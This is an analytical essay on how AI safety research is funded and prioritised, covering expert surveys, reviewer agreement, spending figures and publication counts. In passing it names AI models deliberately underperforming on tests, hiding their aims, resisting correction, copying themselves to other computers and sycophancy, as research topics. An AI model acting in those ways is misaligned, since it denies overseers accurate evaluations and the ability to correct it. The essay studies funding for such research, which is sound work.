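| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
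| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The participants preferred practical evaluation to theory. O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the 15 topics on their shortlist as involving evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Mathematical theories of why deep learning works came near the bottom, and formal verification came 54th. Interpretability showed the same split, with checking and applying its methods ranked 13th and tracing the features and circuits inside a network ranked 60th. Coefficient Giving made a similar distinction in its 2025 call, starring only practical uses of interpretability in that group.

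Most of the top-ranked topics are longer-term safety research, though companies that already use AI agents need to monitor them now. Topics closer to traditional reliability work ranked lower. Uncertainty quantification, the subject of Dietterich's 2015 grant, came 35th.

### What the definitions reward

Access control means limiting who and what can reach a model's weights, to prevent their theft. Only two topics on the list scored higher for importance than access control. Control mechanisms, which are meant to stop an untrusted model from doing damage even if it tries, scored lower for importance but finished 29 places higher, because the raters thought $10 million over two years would achieve much more if spent on control mechanisms.

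A low tractability rating therefore doesn't mean a problem is hopeless. If the statement had specified $100 million over five years, and this had raised access control's rating from 2.75 to 3.6, access control would have ranked above control mechanisms. A foundation with $10 million and a government with $1 billion should draw different conclusions from the same answers.

O'Brien and colleagues listed nine topics separately as long-term opportunities. Most of them are security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for hardware and software, managing the keys that protect a model's weights, and stopping a model from copying itself to another computer. The others include understanding how language models reason, which scored 5 out of 5 for importance but 3.5 for tractability. For the security work, they recommended coordinated programmes lasting two to five years and costing more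 than $10 million each.

The importance statement sets a minimum size for the harm but doesn't measure how far the harm exceeds it. "Strongly agree" is the highest answer available both to someone who expects a topic to prevent a $10 billion cyber-attack and to someone who expects it to prevent human extinction. The survey therefore can't test the argument that longer-term safety should come first because the stakes are so much larger. The wording is also unclear about whether raters should add up many small losses across the economy. Hiring software that wrongly rejects older applicants may never kill anyone, so whether it could cause "severe harm" depends on whether a rater adds up those losses.

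The score doesn't include neglectedness, though neglectedness may have influenced the ratings somewhat, since raters could reasonably think that an extra $10 million would achieve less in a field that already had plenty of funding. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't subtract harmful spillovers from the score. For example, one respondent worried that better forecasting of new abilities, the top-ranked topic, would also help companies build more capable systems.

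The labels matter here too. The hypothetical team that wants to detect when a language model is lying could describe its work as testing for deception, which ranked third, or as "eliciting latent knowledge" (getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its answers don't), which ranked 39th.

### How much depends on three people

Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked topic, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 3, the topic would have dropped from first to sixth. The scores for overseeing agents, which nine people rated, and detecting hidden abilities, which 16 rated, deserve more trust. Detecting hidden abilities, which includes cases where a model deliberately does badly in a test, came sixth, with the closest agreement of any topic in the survey.

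The shortlist of 15 also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues intended it for topics that scored at least 4 on both questions, but two of the listed topics scored lower on tractability: the reasoning of language models (3.5) and safety in interactions between several AI systems (3.86). The shortlist also omits two topics that do qualify: how AI systems share information with one another, and aligning AI with many different people's values. A funder who used the shortlist without checking the full results would overlook both.

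Verifiable AI architectures, the topic closest to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, had the greatest disagreement in the survey. Twelve people rated the topic, with averages of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability and variances of 2.63 and 2.97. On a five-point scale, variances this large mean that some people gave ratings near the top and others near the bottom. The mildly favourable averages therefore hide a split among experts over an approach on which ARIA has decided to spend £59 million.

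O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 topics from their ranking because too few people had rated them. These include every topic under privacy, ethics, fairness and accountability, along with the safety of robots and vision systems. Most participants were specialists in machine learning or computer science, and they chose which categories to rate, so a funder can't conclude that experts consider the excluded topics unimportant. The survey covers interpretability and robustness reasonably well but leaves out a good deal of conventional reliability research.

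It is also nearly two years old. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged in May 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had already raised questions that their list didn't cover.

### Do researchers want more spent on safety?

All but one of the 53 participants rated at least one topic 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a strong signal to funders, but the survey's design weakens it. They recruited people largely because of their work on these topics, then asked them to rate the subjects they knew best. An expert on robustness who says that $10 million would do a lot for the field may well be right, but may also want some of the money for their own work. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check whether participants favoured their own fields.

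Surveys of the wider AI profession are less exposed to this problem. In the best known, published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 70 per cent thought society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49 per cent in a similar 2016 survey. Most of these researchers didn't work on safety, so few of them stood to gain from such a change.

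The response rate to Grace and colleagues' survey was only 15 per cent. If no non-respondents agreed that safety research should get more priority, about 10 per cent of those invited held that view, and if all of them agreed, about 95 per cent did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who care about safety may have been more willing to answer. Respondents also didn't have to say what they would cut. The survey defined safety research broadly enough to include work on bias as well as on existential risk, so the result supports more safety research overall without favouring either reliability or longer-term safety.

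### How well people can rank proposals

Even a funder who has settled on a topic must choose between proposals, and experts often disagree about which is better. For safety research, the best evidence comes from TASTE, a test by Baig and colleagues. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people read each set of three, discussed it in pairs, and revised their scores.

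Baig and colleagues then checked how often one person's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair. The match rate depended heavily on that person's confidence.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when people felt sure of their judgement afterwards, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Two people who talk may persuade each other without moving closer to what everyone else thinks. The samples are too small to be certain of this, but a funder should hesitate before treating a panel's consensus as evidence that another panel would have made the same choice.

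Larger differences were easier to judge. When a confident reviewer scored two proposals at least two points apart, others shared the preference about 80 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues built the final test from easier pairs like these, which is why their estimates of human agreement are so high. They estimate 77 per cent agreement on the test's 92 pairs, and 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

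People disagreed partly about whether a technique would work and partly because some had misread the text. Lack of time may partly explain this. A reader of Baig and colleagues' post on LessWrong calculated that reviewers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

Weak agreement also occurs outside safety research. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared proposals written by an AI model with proposals based on published papers. They could prefer either proposal or call it a tie. By majority vote, each kind won 25 of the 60 comparisons, with ten ties. All three students gave the same answer only 5 to 12 per cent of the time, depending on which quality they were judging. If they had chosen among the three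 answers at random, they would have been unanimous 11 per cent of the time. They may have agreed so rarely because the two kinds of proposal were about equally good.

### Whether AI models can do it instead

Claude Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, scored 60 per cent. This was barely better than chance, since random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 95 times out of 100. Fable 5 needed a lot of computation to reach that score, as it scored only 48 per cent on its lowest setting.

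The models had two obvious weaknesses. Swapping the order of the proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that answered the original question closely, even though they had been given the human reviewers' instructions not to focus on this. This bias would matter less in a funding call, because the Alignment Project and AI Forge both want proposals that fit the call. But it might still lead a model to rank a dull proposal on exactly the right subject above a much better idea at the edge of that subject.

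In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed, scores on the test have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and have dropped below chance. This is odd because newer models have improved at almost everything else.

A model that is guessing should get about half the pairs right, so one that reliably does worse must be detecting some of the same differences as the researchers and preferring the opposite. Mowshowitz suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research, in which case the "right" answers are partly a matter of opinion. With only 92 pairs, a score slightly below half could also be due to chance. Either way, funders have no good reason yet to let a model choose between safety proposals, though Ebadian and colleagues showed that the models are better at finding flaws in an experiment's design.

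### What disagreement means for peer review

A simple model shows how weak agreement among reviewers could lead to worse decisions. Suppose one of two proposals is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability *p*. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 53 per cent of the time, *p* is about 0.62. A majority vote of three such reviewers picks the better proposal 68 per cent of the time, and a vote of nine picks it 78 per cent of the time. If they agree 68 per cent of the time, *p* is 0.8, so a single reviewer is slightly more accurate than the earlier panel of nine, and a majority vote of three is right 90 per cent of the time.

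On these assumptions, a funder would gain more from choosing a few reviewers with the right expertise and giving them enough time than from recruiting many who skim. Asking reviewers how confident they are would also help. The model overstates the benefit of large panels, because real reviewers have similar training and follow the same fashions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they all underrate theoretical work.

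Peer review can still be useful despite these results. Claude wrote all the TASTE proposals using the same method, so they were probably closer in quality than the applications a funder receives. Reviewers in TASTE did agree about large differences, and they should find it easier to reject the worst of a funder's applications. Choosing between proposals near the cut-off is harder. The Alignment Project's reviewers had to shortlist 101 of more than 800 proposals in about a week, and they probably turned down some that were as good as some they shortlisted.

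A funder could devote most of its reviewing time to the borderline proposals, or choose among them by lottery. With a lottery, the funder would acknowledge how little its reviewers know and avoid favouring conventional proposals or well-known applicants. It could also adopt the White House memo's "golden tickets" for one reviewer's favourite, which make most sense when that reviewer knows something the others don't.

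Funders shouldn't average reviewers' scores when the reviewers disagree about which outcomes matter more. One reviewer may prefer a tool that would reduce errors in hospitals next year, and another a study of systems that hide their aims, even if they agree on how likely each project is to succeed. Adding more reviewers won't resolve that disagreement. The funder has to decide what it is trying to achieve before it sends the proposals out, or the result will depend on which reviewers it happened to invite.

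### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Kate Crawford and other critics of longer-term safety research have long argued that it distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

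Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. Another group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome and, in the later experiments, also how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

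Warnings about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read the warnings rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm than those who had read nothing. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

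One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The earlier result was probably chance, though a small effect remains possible.

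Some readers have claimed more for the study than it can support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as showing that the "distraction" claim is simply false. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of news coverage, which might change which issues people think about at all.

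A larger limitation is that the participants reported their worries but never had to divide a budget, and probably few of them do so in their work. People can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but a grant programme usually has a fixed amount to spend. When Coefficient Giving set aside about $40 million for technical safety research, it could not spend the same money on testing hiring software.

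Public attention could still help both kinds of research if it increases total funding enough. Suppose a funder spends $80 million on reliability and $20 million on longer-term safety, and extinction warnings double the longer-term share to 40 per cent. If the budget stays at $100 million, reliability loses $20 million. If the warnings also lead the government to raise the budget to $150 million, reliability gets $90 million. Reliability keeps its original $80 million if the budget rises to about $133 million. Critics and defenders of longer-term safety research could therefore both be right, at different funders or in different years.

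Public attention can also shift funding in the opposite direction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as job losses and damage to mental health. Advocates of longer-term safety who follow this advice may win more public support for AI safety as a whole, but politicians may respond by spending the money on jobs and mental health instead.

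A better test would show the headlines about existential risk to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials or foundation staff, then ask everyone in the group to divide a fixed sum. It would still capture only their first reaction, since real budgets also depend on earlier commitments, lobbying and which good applications arrive.

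## What counts of money and publications show

Accounts and publication records show what funders have paid for and what researchers have produced, whatever either group says it prefers. The US government publishes some of the most detailed accounts. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) reports that President Trump asked Congress for $7.8 billion for research on computing and networks in fiscal year 2026, including just over $2.8 billion for AI.

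### Safety inside the federal totals

The $2.8 billion consists of $1,834 million that agencies put in a category for AI research and $989 million of AI work that they identified in programmes listed under other headings, such as cybersecurity and robotics. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, account for more than half of the $989 million. Their total across both amounts, $748 million, is larger than any other agency's, so much of what the government counts as AI research is probably medical research.

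The AI category has six focus areas. One covers interpretability, controllability and steerability, along with defences against AI-driven cyber-attacks, data leaks and tampered models. Robustness work falls under a second area, evaluation under a third, and privacy mainly under the cybersecurity category. None of the six areas has its own figure.

Nobody can therefore work out from these accounts how the government divides its money between reliability and longer-term safety. Even a whole programme could be too small to notice in the totals. If AI Forge made six awards of $1.5 million in a year, they would come to $9 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the AI request.

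The accounts do show how AI fared against other computing research. The request for AI was a third below the 2025 estimate of $4.2 billion, but the request for the rest fell just as steeply, so AI kept its 36 per cent share. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the president proposed cutting the AI category by a quarter and other computing research by 70 per cent. This fits the administration's claim to put AI first, at least within the NSF.

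These are only requests, and the Council notes that actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed them. The president sent this budget to Congress in May 2025, two months before he published the AI Action Plan, so the figures can't show whether the plan's section on interpretability, control and robustness led to any new spending.

### What philanthropists give

The most recent overview of private funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. The table shows the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026.

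| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
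| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

The sums are rough because some funders give money to others on the list and many of the figures are best guesses. Several of the 2026 figures are targets. Coefficient's $1 billion, for example, is what it plans to spend on catastrophic risks of all kinds. By mid-October, its public lists showed about $287 million in grants for the year, and Manifund knew of three unlisted awards totalling at least $240 million. Together, these grants come to a little over half of the planned amount.

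If the expected total is roughly right, longer-term safety is much less neglected than it was. An extra $1 million would have increased the 2025 total by 0.18 per cent, but would increase the 2026 total by only 0.05 per cent. Under the formula that multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness, a dollar given in 2026 is worth less than a third as much as one given in 2025, unless the problem has become more important or more tractable. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner might well have made it more important.

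### One grant under two definitions

Even for a completed year, the total depends on what is counted. Coefficient's spending on AI safety in 2025 was $324 million counting only its main AI fund, or $409 million including a second fund for opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks. Coefficient itself says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field.

Definitions of safety differ even more. A widely used older estimate, last updated in January 2025, counts only research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as extinction. It leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation.

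In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell. Manifund counts the fund's whole total of $35 million as AI safety funding, including this grant. The older definition doesn't cover studies of whether AI treats different groups fairly, so it would exclude the grant.

The definition matters most for universities. The older estimate of their contribution ranges from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on whether it counts only academics connected with effective altruism or also others whose work is relevant to safety. The author chose $1 million as a cautious best guess. Two funders could agree on who is doing what and still disagree about whether academic safety research is badly neglected or reasonably well funded.

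### What companies spend

AI companies don't publish their safety budgets, so outsiders estimate them from staff numbers. One estimate, based on staff numbers from several years ago, multiplied the likely size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. The total for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

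More recently, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and each costs $600,000 a year, as the older estimate assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic, the total is $180 million. That is 1.5 per cent of the $12 billion that Anthropic alone spent on its operations in a year. The $180 million figure may be too low, since salaries have probably risen and experiments on large models need a lot of computing power.

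Bengio and colleagues asked companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Estimates of safety team sizes can't show how far companies fall short of this, because engineers who reduce wrong answers in a chatbot would count towards the third but may not belong to a safety team.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 255 of 1,272 company papers (20 per cent) and 438 of 3,140 university papers (14 per cent). The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and published little about problems that appear once people are using the models. A reliability funder could take this as a sign that public money would add most in studying these problems, although companies may study them without publishing the results.

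In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) had an AI model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. By this count, the share of safety publications was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, contrary to the companies' reputations. But readers pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research, and he agreed he would need to redo the analysis.

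Safety's share of company publications is probably higher than its share of spending. Companies keep secret most of their work on making leading models more capable, because rivals could copy it, but they often have little reason to hide safety research. DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, so its safety share looks smaller than it would in a count of language model research alone.

Money that companies give away is easier to trace. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported a joint fund for outside research in 2023. Its total of just over $10 million also includes money from Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, so adding the fund to the philanthropic figures could count some money twice.

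### Which papers count as safety research

The systematic review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh gives the impression that safety research is mostly about reliability. They searched two academic databases for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with words for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations.

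They then read the titles and abstracts, followed by the full texts, and removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers. While reading, they added their own keywords to each paper, which they used to sort the papers by method and by the risk addressed.

The largest of the eight groups of risks was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data or blurred images. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which includes AI systems that resist correction and most of the papers on extinction. Dietterich's 2015 project on unfamiliar inputs would therefore fit among the most common subjects, and Fallenstein's on correctable agents among the least common.

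Some of this pattern comes from how the search was done. The search term "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data, while a paper on correctable agents might use none of the three safety words. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the longer-term research appears. But they also excluded studies of single applications, which probably removed a good deal of ordinary reliability work, such as tests of one hospital's scanner. Their search ended in November 2023, before most of the recent growth in safety research.

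Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used AI models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. They defined safety as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and put the reliability of narrower systems in a separate class. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent).

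For 2023, Silva and Oduro found a share of 1.5 per cent, in line with the 1 to 3 per cent that Bengio and colleagues cited at the time. Two years later, the share was more than four times as large. The 1 to 3 per cent figure no longer describes the leading conferences, so it is no longer good evidence of how neglected the field is.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Two AI models agreed for 98 per cent of papers on whether to keep the paper as possible safety or ethics research, but they agreed less on whether safety was one of its main goals. The upward trend is more certain, because the share rose in much the same way with and without the papers where safety was a side issue.

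Where a study draws the line between safety and reliability has a much larger effect on the counts. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, sorted 6,442 papers and classed 45 per cent as safety, 46 per cent as ethics and the rest as mixed. They counted robustness and the measurement of uncertainty as safety. Silva and Oduro applied their own method to 1,882 of these safety papers and classed only 27 per cent as safety, with 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and 10 per cent as ethics.

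| Study | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Any AI research with a clear safety motive | Noise and outliers the largest subject |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Safety and reliability of generative AI | 20% of company papers, 14% of university papers |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety, including robustness and uncertainty | 45% of safety and ethics papers |
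| Silva and Oduro | Work on highly capable systems only | 6.4% of all conference papers in 2025 |

Even the narrow class contains a lot of work on present systems. Interpretability, attacks that test a model's safeguards, and alignment training make up 72 per cent of it, and researchers mostly do this work on existing models. Theory of the kind Fallenstein worked on fell from 18 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. The number of theory papers rose from about six to about eight, so the share fell because nearly all the newcomers chose other subjects, not because theorists left.

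### Safety scores that rise with capability

A funder who wants additionality also needs to know whether a problem would have shrunk without the grant. Only some safety problems become less common as companies build more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested which safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability.

The researchers put the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale, then found the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. This combination captured 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

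They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. With no ties, the correlation for *n* models is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

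| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions, as used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
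| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −0.67 |

The choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose one model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and reports 90 per cent confidence in every answer, while another answers 60 per cent correctly and reports 60 per cent confidence. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. The Brier score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, yet the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. A company could therefore improve its model's Brier score just by making the model more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and good Brier scores in language models, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that isolates errors in confidence.

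These figures cover models from 2024 and earlier. The correlations may have changed since, but later evidence is patchy. New safety benchmarks have appeared, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes progress on responsible AI as uneven and slower than the spread of AI. The falling scores on TASTE suggest that judging safety proposals may be another skill that doesn't automatically improve with capability.

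A subject can be worth studying even if its benchmark scores correlate highly with general ability, because a model with far fewer misconceptions may still give dangerous advice in rare cases that a benchmark average can hide. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful. The correlation is best used to set a baseline. Suppose a grant pays for a new training method, and the resulting model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 70. If other models that improved equally in general ability went from 70 to 78, the method probably added two points, and companies would have achieved the other eight anyway.

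Funders could ask applicants for this comparison, or for a test of the same model with and without the new method. The exclusion in NSF's 2023 programme had a similar aim, but reviewers had to apply it from a written description.

By this standard, some of the best candidates for public money are problems that stay the same or get worse as models improve, which in 2024 included bias and sycophancy. The hypothetical team testing hiring software for age discrimination would have had a good case that its work wouldn't happen without a grant, even though its subject is no longer a White House priority. But companies could reduce bias through deliberate work, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that a grant is necessary.

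### Priorities compared with results

Stated priorities and publications match most closely on interpretability. The 2025 Action Plan made it a headline priority, many funders invite proposals on it, and it is the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's safety class, with 761 of 2,182 papers. But that count combines practical uses of interpretability with tracing circuits inside a network. Coefficient and the experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey favoured practical uses, and the experts ranked circuit tracing far lower. The count therefore doesn't show whether researchers are doing the kind of interpretability work that funders want.

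Stated priorities and published research differ most clearly on dangerous behaviour in advanced systems. Both the surveyed experts and Coefficient treated it as a high priority, yet Silva and Oduro found only 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk. Together these make up 1.3 per cent of safety papers.

Some of this gap comes from the counting method, which assigns each paper only one main topic and leaves out workshop papers, company reports and papers published only online. Research funded by Coefficient's 2025 call would also have had little time to reach a conference that year. Counts for 2026 and 2027 will be a fairer test of whether the money changed what researchers work on.

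Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of papers from 2020 to 2025 while safety's share grew thirteenfold, so ethics did not lose share overall, despite fears that longer-term safety would crowd out work on present harms. However, ethics' share fell to 4.2 per cent at the general machine-learning and language conferences, and it might have grown if safety had not attracted so many researchers. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts.

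For funders choosing between reliability and longer-term safety, the most serious gap in the data is spending on reliability. Philanthropic totals cover mainly longer-term safety, federal accounts mix both with the rest of AI, and companies spend unknown amounts on making their products dependable. In the $100 million example, the amount companies already spent on reliability sharply changed the best split. Nobody has published an estimate of the real amount, so a funder following that reasoning has to guess the number it depends on most.
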